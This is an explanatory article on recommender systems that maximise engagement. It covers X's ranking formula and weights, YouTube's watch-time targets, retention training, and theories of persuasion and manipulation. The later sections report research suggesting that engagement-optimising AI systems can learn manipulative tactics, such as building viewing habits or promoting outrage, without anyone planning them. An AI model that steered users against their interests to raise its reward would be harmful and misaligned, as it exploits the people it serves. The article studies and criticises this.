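# Recommender systems that maximise engagement: how they persuade people to keep watching, and what users can do about it

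## What is a recommender system that maximises engagement?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user of a service. Recommender systems fill YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You feed and most of Facebook and Instagram. They also pick the films that Netflix suggests and the products that Amazon suggests. On the large video and social media platforms, an item's place depends mainly on a prediction of how likely the user is to watch it, click on it or react to it. Measurable use of this kind is called engagement. A recommender system maximises engagement when its designers have set it to put first the items likely to bring the most engagement.

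### One person opens a video app

Suppose Ruth opens a video app and doesn't search for anything. The service holds billions of videos, and her phone screen has room for about four at a time. The software quickly and roughly narrows the billions to a few hundred candidates. It then estimates how likely Ruth is to engage with each one and sorts them by that estimate, with some adjustments so that a single channel does not fill the screen. The estimate is based mostly on how people who behave like Ruth responded to similar videos. In an example YouTube gave in 2021, if people who like the same tennis videos as a viewer also enjoy jazz, the system may suggest jazz to that viewer, even if they have never played a jazz video.

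When Ruth leaves one video after eight seconds and watches the next for eleven minutes, the software logs both, and both affect what it shows her next. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published an essay with a rough calculation of how much data TikTok collects this way. Someone who spends an hour a day on the app for four years, skipping half the videos and watching 20 seconds of each of the rest, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even with all that data, most individual guesses are wrong. According to the same essay, users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. But users can easily swipe past a wrong guess, and across millions of people the guesses are accurate enough to matter.

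The same app could instead give Ruth a chronological feed, which would show her posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, and run out once she had caught up. She would determine what could appear by choosing which accounts to follow, and the software would have nothing to predict. Twitter worked almost this way until 2016, except that the accounts a person followed could also share other people's posts. Search starts from a request, so the platform has far less choice over what to show than it does on a home page. If Ruth types "dripping tap", the results have to be about taps.

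In practice, recommendation overlaps with subscriptions and search. YouTube's home page mixes recommendations with videos from channels the viewer subscribes to, and in October 2012 YouTube began to adjust its search rankings, too, in favour of videos that keep people watching. According to YouTube, recommendations brought in more viewing in 2021 than either subscriptions or search.

### What people do and what they say

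An engagement signal is a recorded user action that the system predicts and learns from. On a video app, these signals include clicks and watch time, the number of seconds a person spends on a video. In a feed of posts, the closest equivalent to watch time is dwell time, the number of seconds a person spends with a post on screen. Other signals include likes, comments, shares, skips, taps on "not interested" and returning the next day. Platforms have combined these signals differently. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute described Facebook as adding up likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube as predicting watch time. TikTok appeared to combine likes, comments and play time, and to give special weight to videos that people watch to the end.

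Recommender systems use these signals as a substitute for larger aims. A company may care about next year's revenue, or about whether Ruth is glad to have the app, but neither helps the software choose between two videos at a given moment. It can use clicks and watch time because it gets them immediately, for every item.

Besides tracking what Ruth does, platforms gather some evidence of what she says, through ratings and surveys. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked a stated preference. The two can differ. Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on YouTube's recommender system for more than a decade, admitted in 2021 to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To catch such cases, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on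 videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewings come with a survey answer, so for the rest a model estimates the rating the viewer would have given.

A larger example comes from a recent lawsuit, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US government's claim that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, holds an illegal monopoly. Users had told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. Facebook tried showing some users 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, and time on the app hardly changed in either group. The judge took this behaviour as a better guide than the surveys to what users want. That inference is open to question, because time on an app doesn't measure whether people are pleased to have stayed.

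"Maximises engagement" is therefore a simplification, and it fits some companies better than others. The judge found that Meta's goal is for users to spend as much time on its apps as possible. YouTube now gives its system two goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. It lists survey responses as evidence of satisfaction, but most of the signals it lists are still actions: what people watch, how long they watch, and what they ignore, like, share or dismiss. YouTube has no fixed formula for combining these signals. A YouTube director told the trade publication PPC Land that time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier.

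### Why platforms want it

Most of these services are free to use and make their money from advertising. The French Treasury describes this as a two-sided market, in which a platform gathers users' attention on one side and sells it on the other. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, say the business relies on keeping people online for as long as possible to show them more advertising.

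advertising revenue = hours spent × advertisements shown per hour × price per advertisement

A hypothetical app has one million daily users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it, for a total of 500,000 hours. It shows 20 advertisements per hour of use and earns one cent for each, so it shows 10 million advertisements and earns $100,000 a day. If better ranking raises the average to 36 minutes, the total rises to 600,000 hours and daily revenue to $120,000, with no new users and no change in the price of advertisements.

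Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). It showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher. Together, these increases imply growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25), close to the 26% by which advertising revenue grew. Meta can show more advertisements because it has more users, because users stay longer, or because it puts more advertisements in their feeds, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the growth came from people spending more time on its apps.

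A company could also raise revenue by showing more advertisements per hour, at the risk of driving people away. The risk looks modest for Facebook. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cited an experiment in which Facebook showed a small group of users no advertisements, and they spent only 7% more time on Facebook. Longer visits also give the company more data, which makes its recommender system more effective, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal commentary.

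Subscriptions give a company less reason than advertising does to maximise viewing time. Netflix's plan without advertisements cost $17.99 a month in 2025, according to the court, and a subscriber pays that whether she watches for two hours or sixty. An extra hour earns Netflix nothing directly. Netflix needs her to renew, so it still has reason to recommend things she will watch, but much less reason to get her to watch a fourth episode tonight. Many companies now make money from both subscriptions and advertising. Netflix also sells a cheaper plan with advertisements, and YouTube sells a subscription that removes them. European regulators require Meta to offer versions of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. These cost €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than 0.01% of users have subscribed.

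### From star ratings to strangers' videos

Amazon ran the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s. It recommended products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Netflix followed in 2000 with a system based on stated preferences, which tried to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. In 2006, Netflix released 100 million ratings by half a million customers and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions, which drew many researchers into the field.

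YouTube began work on its own recommender system in 2008 and at first favoured videos that attracted clicks. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead, Business Insider reported. Views immediately fell by 20%, YouTube later recalled, while time spent watching rose. When YouTube explained the change to video makers that August, it treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found and promised "more revenue for you". A spokeswoman said the next change, a "focus on satisfaction" that drew on surveys, shares and likes, came in 2016, according to Fortune (2019).

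Social networks also came to recommend videos by strangers, though their early feeds showed posts from friends and from accounts that the user had chosen to follow. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its main feed from videos by anyone, and its users spend more than 70% of their time there. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos that strangers had posted and an algorithm had picked. The judge attributed this partly to users posting in public less than they used to, which leaves Meta with fewer friends' posts to show.

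### Persuasion, nudge and manipulation

A system that picks what people see also influences what they do next. One form of that influence is persuasion, an attempt to change what someone believes or does through an appeal they can weigh and refuse. A video app persuades when it puts "because you watched three videos about bread" beside a suggestion. Netflix and Spotify have found that recommendations work better when they include a reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

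In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg began to study interactive products designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. He calls these products persuasive technology, and his definition excludes coercion and deception. As a simple example, an app's designers might add a counter that shows Ruth a congratulatory message when she has opened the app 30 days in a row, so that she comes back on day 31.

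A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option while leaving the others open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, added that a nudge should help people make better decisions by their own standards. A bedtime reminder that stays on unless the viewer turns it off would qualify. Autoplay is also a default, since it starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, but where it serves the platform against the viewer's interests, it doesn't meet Thaler and Sunstein's condition. Writers on software often call it a nudge anyway. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) treat ranking itself as a nudge, because the top place makes an item easier to choose and a short list hides everything left off it. They also note that no layout is neutral, since even a chronological feed has to put something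 first.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation, often covertly. An app would manipulate Ruth if it showed her a red badge for a message that didn't exist to get her to open the feed. Few people would dispute that this is manipulation, but definitions differ on how much concealment or intent is required, so they also differ on whether engagement ranking counts.

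## How does the system choose what will keep someone watching?

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its software for outsiders to follow most of the process. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), it released the code for the For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app, in January 2026. That release left out the numbers that determine how much a like or a reply counts, but X added them on 13 August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described an older version, which Twitter published in 2023, as a standard system for predicting engagement, of the kind most large platforms use.

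### From millions of posts to a few thousand

Suppose Ruth opens X. Its most accurate model is too slow to run on every post while she waits, so the software first collects a few thousand plausible candidates. These come mainly from two programs, according to the description that X (2026) published with its code in May. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts Ruth follows, and Phoenix searches posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

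Phoenix represents Ruth as a list of numbers, based on her history on X, and each post as another list of the same length. Training adjusts the numbers until people's lists match those of posts they tend to engage with. To measure a match, Phoenix multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, Ruth might be (0.9, 0.1) and a post about sourdough (0.8, 0.2), which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A football post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18, so Phoenix picks the sourdough post. Even the small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers, and nobody decides what any of them stands for.

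Filters then remove duplicates, posts Ruth has already seen, posts that are too old, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traced the August code with the help of AI, found that 50 posts come through scoring and 35 of them reach the feed. The other 15 are spares, in case a later safety check removes some posts.

### Predicting what Ruth will do

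A second Phoenix model examines each candidate more closely. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The model takes in the post and a record of what Ruth has liked, replied to and shared. It produces probabilities, such as a 4% chance that she will like the post and a 1% chance that she will reply. X's description from May lists 15 predicted actions, four of which are signs of dislike: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model also estimates how many seconds she will spend on the post.

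X's engineers have mostly stopped writing rules about what makes a post relevant. X says they removed every hand-designed feature and left the model to find patterns in users' histories.

The model evaluates each post against Ruth's history, without comparing it with the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same prediction whatever else is in the batch, so X can easily store and reuse it. If Ruth refreshes within three minutes, her new feed may come from the same pool of scored posts, so it can look much like the old one.

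### Adding up the predictions

X combines the predictions into one score for each post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action) + (weight for time × predicted seconds)

The weights are numbers in a configuration file. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed those in the August release, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
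| Replies, quotes the post or sends it in a private message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Opens an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

Hutchinson (2026), citing Business Insider in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives the same figures for copied links, replies, follows, reposts and likes. The weight for viewing time, 0.004 per second, comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and is less certain than the others. At that rate, 125 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen.

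Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that Ruth herself will like or report the post. The formula doesn't count how many people have already done so. When the weights came out, some readers divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Reports need a large weight because they are rare. Antipov explains that the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If Ruth has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

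Other people's actions still matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. If people who behave like Ruth have reported similar posts, the model predicts a higher chance that she will report one too. X counts a negative reaction this way only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person reacting. This makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing the link and reporting it together, though their reports could still affect moderation.

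### Why the less liked post can win

The probabilities in this example are invented. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, and post B is a claim that dishwashers are a waste of money, with a long argument underneath.

| | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
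| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Time | 0.004 | 10 seconds | 0.040 | 30 seconds | 0.120 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.137 | | 0.294 |

Ruth is two and a half times as likely to like the kitchen post and twice as likely to dismiss the dishwasher post, yet the dishwasher post scores more than twice as high. Replies give it the largest advantage, 0.150 points, and time adds another 0.080. The system counts a reply of "how lovely" the same as one of "what nonsense". The result depends on Ruth rarely tapping "not interested". If the model estimated that chance at 0.6% for the dishwasher post instead of 0.2%, the post would score about 0.121 and the kitchen post would rank higher.

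X has changed some weights since August. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the start of December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. With those two changes and the other weights left alone, Post A would score about 0.145 and Post B about 0.277, so Post B would still rank higher.

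### Variety, strangers and advertisements

The example leaves out a bonus that X includes in the sum and several adjustments it makes afterwards. Some of these could reverse the result. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if Ruth doesn't follow its author, which would cut Post B to 0.220, still ahead of Post A. But if Ruth and her friend with the kitchen follow each other, Post A can qualify for a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. Post A would then score 0.287, which is higher than Post B's score if Ruth doesn't follow Post B's author.

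X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Later posts keep less, but never below 25%. If Post B were its author's third post in the batch, its score would fall to about 0.128, just below the kitchen's original 0.137. Another step skips some high-scoring posts that closely resemble others. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much this step favours score over variety, and X had it at 0.65 in August.

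Posts go to the bottom if the model predicts that people will dislike them more than like them. To help little-known authors, X's software can lift a post to around 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

The software adds advertisements in the last step. It separates posts that are suitable to appear beside an advertisement from posts that aren't, then places advertisements among the suitable ones. This can move users' posts out of their ranked order, so a post with a higher score may appear below one that is safer for advertisers. The software also puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place and any survey in twelfth.

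### Learning from the response

Whether Ruth replies to the dishwasher post or scrolls past it, the system gains another example of how someone with her history responds to a post like that. Training compares the model's predictions with the outcomes in a vast number of such examples and adjusts the model to reduce the errors. A reply also has a quicker effect, because it joins the history that Phoenix uses to find candidates for her next visit.

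The result is a feedback loop. Predictions determine what Ruth sees, which affects what she does, and her actions then shape later predictions. But the system gets no response to posts it never displays. If it wrongly predicts that Ruth dislikes poetry, it may show her so little poetry that it never discovers the mistake. Engineers therefore build in some exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn more about them. X gives places to posts by little-known authors partly for this purpose.

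### When the target is watch time

A video service can replace most of the formula with a single prediction of how many seconds a person will watch. In 2023, YouTube counted a video that the viewer ignored as zero and one that the viewer left after a minute as one minute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

expected watch time = chance of a click × average viewing time after a click

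Suppose a video with a lurid thumbnail has a 20% chance of a click, but people who click leave after 30 seconds, so its expected watch time is 6 seconds. A lecture has a 5% chance of a click, but people who click stay for eight minutes, so its expected watch time is 24 seconds. A system that ranks by clicks puts the video with the lurid thumbnail first, while one that ranks by watch time puts the lecture first. YouTube hoped for this kind of change when it switched from clicks to watch time in 2012.

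In 2016, Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin published YouTube's method of predicting watch time. They trained a model on records of when YouTube had displayed videos to viewers. A display counted once if the viewer ignored the video, and in proportion to the time watched if the viewer watched it. The model learned the ratio of the watched total to the ignored total. If YouTube displayed a video 1,000 times and 50 people each watched four minutes, the ratio would be 200 ÷ 950, or about 0.21. This is close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per display because most displays don't lead to a click.

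Ranking videos by watch time favours long ones. A two-minute video that tells Ruth how to fix her dripping tap can add at most two minutes of watch time, however useful it is, while a rambling twenty-minute one can add far more. Giving extra weight to videos that people finish favours short ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company had lifted its length limit, possibly because people were more likely to finish them.

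X now also takes into account how long people look at posts. Twitter's 2023 formula didn't appear to include this "dwell time", and the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed its absence because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share or like. X's August 2026 code does include time. In October, Musk said that X was working on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X had not explained how much weight it would give these predictions.

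### When the target is a future visit

A system that scores each video separately can miss the combined effect of the videos someone watches in an evening. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial which sequences of choices work best over time. It makes a choice, observes what follows, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a better total result. By 2019, Google researchers had tested reinforcement learning on YouTube for the step that gathers candidate videos.

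Engineers have to decide what counts as a good result. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system trained to bring people back sooner by minimising the total time between their visits. Suppose one series of videos keeps Ruth watching for 40 minutes and she returns 20 hours later, while another keeps her for 25 minutes and she returns eight hours later. A system that maximises watch time in the current visit would choose the first series, while one trained to shorten the gap between visits would choose the second.

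Return visits are harder for the system to learn from than watch time. Ruth may see dozens of videos in a visit, and the system finds out only hours later whether she returns. It can't tell which video brought her back, and her day at work may have influenced her more than any of the videos did. The method worked well enough for the company to keep using it in a short-video app of the size given in the paper's title. The engineers reported that it "improves user retention and DAU significantly and consistently" (DAU is the number of people who use the app each day).

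Ruth may come back sooner because she enjoyed herself or because she has picked up a habit she would like to break, and the gap between visits is the same in both cases. Longer-term targets may also give a system an incentive to change what people want, not only to respond to it.

### Recommenders built on language models

Since 2025, companies have been rebuilding parts of this process around large language models. A language model writes by predicting one piece of text after another, and a generative recommender picks videos in much the same way. Engineers give each video a short code, with similar codes for similar videos. The model uses the codes of videos Ruth has watched to predict the code of one she might watch next.

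*PLUM* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Google has launched on YouTube. Google's engineers trained an existing language model further on YouTube data, so that it connected the codes with video descriptions and people's behaviour. They then trained it to produce recommendations. In their tests, a model that had already learned from text gave better results than one trained from scratch. This makes sense, because such a model already contains information about sourdough, for example, before anyone clicks on a video about it.

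Writing codes piece by piece takes time, especially when the system needs a long list of candidates. In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's engineers avoid this delay by adapting a language model to rank many candidates at once. They also cite language-model recommenders at Spotify, for podcasts, and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

Language models improve how a system finds matches, but the system still learns what counts as a good match largely from users' behaviour. A better model may therefore just be better at finding whatever keeps people watching. It may also be harder to inspect. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that with X's Grok-based ranking, more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks, where even the company's own engineers can't follow them (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

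### How a tactic appears without a plan

Suppose someone uploads two versions of a video about taps, one titled "How to fix a dripping tap" and the other "The mistake most plumbers make". The second title keeps people watching longer because they wait to hear what the mistake is. The system records the extra seconds and shows that version to more people. It may then predict longer viewing for other videos with similar titles, and other uploaders copy what does well. Soon, many videos hold back their main point until the end. This can happen without any engineer writing a rule that favours suspense, and without the model having a concept of it.

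Anger may spread on X in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a study led by Stanford researchers found that X's For You feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), the study examined the feeds of 715 American users and found that the algorithm tended to promote posts that provoke anger. Reactions to these posts, especially replies, made them more visible, and the effect was stronger among Democrats. The August weights could produce this pattern if people are quick to reply to things that annoy them, since a reply counts ten times as much as a like of equal probability. The study doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted to make users angrier.

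People who post also adapt to the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of American politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It attributes such effects to both the algorithm and its users, and considers it a mistake to blame only one.

A company can still step in once it notices a tactic, and if it doesn't, it can't so easily call the result an accident. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no points for predicted replies. Mick thought this penalty was probably active but couldn't confirm it from the public code. If it is active, X has stopped rewarding a tactic that its own formula used to reward.

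### What the code doesn't reveal

X said it published the August code partly so that people could find out "why they see particular content", according to Social Media Today. But Ruth can't use the code alone to find out why a particular post appears in her feed. She would also need the trained model that X uses and the full record of her behaviour that the model takes as input.

X's 2026 releases have become more useful over the year. After the first, researchers complained to Engadget that X had held back the weights, the training data and any model they could run. By August, X had published the weights and the code it uses to train Phoenix, and outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X invites outsiders to audit and criticise the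 ranking code.

For experiments outside the company, however, X supplies synthetic data instead of its users' real histories. It has good reason to withhold the real histories, since publishing them would expose millions of people's private behaviour, but researchers lose a lot without them. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that data matters much more than code here. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Outsiders also cannot easily check that the live feed runs the published version. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the code released in 2023 was inauthentic, but called the release highly redacted and incomplete.

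The code also leaves out the results of live experiments. In a typical one, a platform might set the reply weight to 5 for half a million users and 6 for another half a million, then keep whichever does better on a measure it has chosen. By Mick's count, X changed the weight of "not interested" four times between August and about the start of December, making it more negative each time. We can see the new weights, but not which experiments, if any, led to them, or whether X was looking for more satisfied users or longer visits. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said after the January release that new users were spending more time on the app, which hints that X was looking for longer visits.

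*Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish their input data, their weights, and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. X has published its weights. If it also published the measure it uses to choose between sets of weights, outsiders would have a much better idea of what the feed is for.

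## What is the system persuading people to do, and for whom?

The design of a video app can push Ruth towards at least six behaviours or beliefs, called persuasion goals: watching the next video, staying longer tonight, coming back tomorrow, reacting where other people can see it, buying something, and believing something. These goals can conflict. An advertisement that sends Ruth to a shop ends her visit, and a video that annoys her into replying tonight may put her off opening the app tomorrow.

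Different parts of the app serve different goals. Autoplay gets users to the next video, and a counter of consecutive days brings them back. In X's formula, the large weights for replies and copied links favour posts that people reply to or pass on. Getting users to buy things is mostly the advertisers' goal, and they pay the platform for the chance to pursue it. None of the 15 actions that X's model predicts is a change of belief, so the formula gives no weight to whether a post changes users' minds.

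### Behaviour first, beliefs as a side effect

Suppose Ruth and her brother both watch a video about unsafe tap water to the end, Ruth because it convinces her and her brother because he can't believe how wrong it is. The system records the same watch time for both. If such videos hold people's attention, the system may show Ruth twenty of them in a month, and she may start buying bottled water. Her belief would then have changed, although nobody set out to change it and the system never measured it.

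Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as an AI system changing what its users believe, whether or not anyone intended it. Under this definition, the bottled water would count, but autoplay that leads Ruth into a fourth cooking video would not, unless it also changed something she believes. Yet their examples of persuasion include getting people to watch videos and click on search results, so they use the word more broadly than they define it. Their definition suits chatbots, which take up much of their paper, better than feeds. Fogg's older definition covers behaviour as well as attitudes. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, use the broader term "influence" for any intervention that changes what people believe, want, feel or do.

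The definition of persuasion affects what counts as evidence of it. An experiment could find that a feed didn't change people's political opinions, even if they watched for an hour longer than they meant to.

### Coercion, deception, trades and nudges

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model a recommender system as an agent whose reward depends on what the user does. It shows Ruth some videos, she picks one or leaves, and it learns from her choice. Both sides try, within their limits, to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

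expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose Ruth sees a video called "Fix any tap in two minutes". She thinks it has a 50% chance of solving her problem, which is worth 10 points to her, and a 50% chance of wasting her time, which is worth −4. Her expected utility from clicking is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. Leaving is worth 0, so she clicks.

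Burr and colleagues classify influence by the part of this calculation it affects. Coercion restricts the options. Making Ruth sit through an advertisement before the video will play is a mild form of coercion. Deception distorts her estimate of what she will get. If the video actually has only a 10% chance of helping, its expected utility is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6, and she clicks only because the title misled her.

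They call everything else persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In a trade, both sides gain. Ruth fixes her tap and the platform gets four minutes of viewing, but the system serves her interests only because doing so serves its own goal. A nudge, such as telling her that her friends have watched something, works on her habits and mental shortcuts without changing the facts or her options. It may leave her better or worse off.

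An ordinary evening on a video app can include all four, and the system can't easily distinguish them. Burr and colleagues note that a click shows an item was rewarding enough to click on, but not why. A system that learns from clicks will therefore repeat whatever got them, whether that was a trick or a good trade.

Search gives clearer feedback than a feed does. When Ruth finds out how to fix her tap, she leaves, and a search engine can count her departure as a success. In a feed, one video may make her want to watch another. Over months, using the feed may also change her beliefs or tastes, which Burr and colleagues treat separately as second-order effects.

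### Is engagement ranking manipulation?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink might have friends who parade the finest martinis in front of them. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing and take it into account. If other friends quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the drinker will see them and stay sober, that is manipulation, even though it leads to the decision the drinker would have wanted to make.

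The martini case poses a problem for critics of feeds. At one in the morning, Ruth may know that the app is tempting her, feel that she should stop, and watch another video anyway. On this account, the app hasn't manipulated her, though it may have done something else wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to define, and asks whether a cigarette packet must explain the psychology of its own health warning. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. Smokers can work out roughly why the warning is there, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for it to turn smokers into drinkers. By this test, the same feed could manipulate one user and not another. Suppose Ruth assumes that the app shows her what she will be gladdest to have seen, when it actually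 ranks by watch time. The influence is hidden from her, but not from her brother if he assumes that the app is designed to keep him watching.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, dispute that manipulation has to be hidden. They call covertness a good proxy for manipulation but point out that guilt trips can work openly. An app that warned Ruth "you'll lose your 30-day streak" would be applying this kind of open pressure. Susser and colleagues would reply that if she notices the pressure and gives in, the decision is still hers.

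In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider four criteria for manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Engagement ranking clearly meets the incentives criterion, because influencing people can raise the system's reward in training. They give the example of steering viewers into a long video series, which people then keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. A system has more opportunities to influence people when it optimises over a longer period. No single recommendation can create a habit, but a system trained on weeks of behaviour could learn to build one.

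Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues require only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, even if it isn't conscious. X's model scores each post separately, which involves little planning. A system trained to bring people back sooner comes closer to planning. Engineers can produce the same result without any planning by the model if they keep testing versions and choosing whichever brings more engagement. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can take its intent from its designer. It is easier to prove that a company chose watch time as the target than that a neural network is planning.

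Carroll and colleagues ask how much a person must know about an influence before it stops being covert. Ruth may know that an algorithm picks her videos without knowing what it is trained to achieve, or why it picked this one. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues also say that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. "Coerced" seems too strong a word for Ruth at one in the morning, since she can still close the app.

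Whether the feed harms Ruth depends on what we compare it with. She might be worse off than with a chronological feed, but better off than with a rival's app or nothing to watch. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts even leaving the laundry undone for an evening as a harm, and argues that small losses can add up to years of scrolling. Whether an hour of scrolling was a loss also depends on whether Ruth wanted to spend it that way.

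The word "manipulation" fits particular tactics, such as a fake notification or a title that conceals what a video contains, much better than it fits engagement ranking as a whole. Engagement ranking does create an incentive to manipulate, and it uses the targeting that Susser and colleagues think makes manipulative practices worse, but intent varies between systems, and how hidden the influence is varies between users. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues took platforms' earlier need to demote clickbait and angry posts as some evidence that these systems can learn manipulative behaviour without anyone planning it.

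### Who sets the rules

YouTube influences Ruth from a position of greater power. It sets the system's goal and rules, and she can only respond within them. It can compare her viewing history with millions of other people's, while she sees only her own feed. YouTube can also experiment on her. It tells users that an experiment is a test "to measure how you react" to product features, and it invites them to send feedback. Ruth can't run an experiment on YouTube's ranking with half a million other users. An opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, argues that experiments which materially alter people's behaviour should require their informed consent.

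YouTube's Subscriptions page lists new videos from the channels a user has chosen to follow, newest first, so it is the part of YouTube where users' own choices count most. In April 2024, YouTube tested a "Most Relevant" view on phones, which prioritised the channels a person watched most or had used recently. Users had to select it, and the regular feed stayed the default, according to a notice quoted by TechBriefly. YouTube called the test "a tiny experiment".

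In 2026, a "Most relevant" block appeared at the top of YouTube's Subscriptions page for some users who had not selected it, PiunikaWeb reported. It pushed the newest uploads further down. Security Boulevard's *The Engagement Ratchet*, an opinion piece by a security company, says that the videos in the block came from channels the user already followed and that users found no way to turn it off. Some hid it with ad-blocker filters. YouTube had recently disabled another workaround, an addition to the page's web address that restored the old list layout. Android Authority's *YouTube is ruining the Subscriptions section with a new test* describes a separate test on televisions, in which viewers had to get past a block of recommendations, then live streams, then a row of short videos to reach the chronological list.

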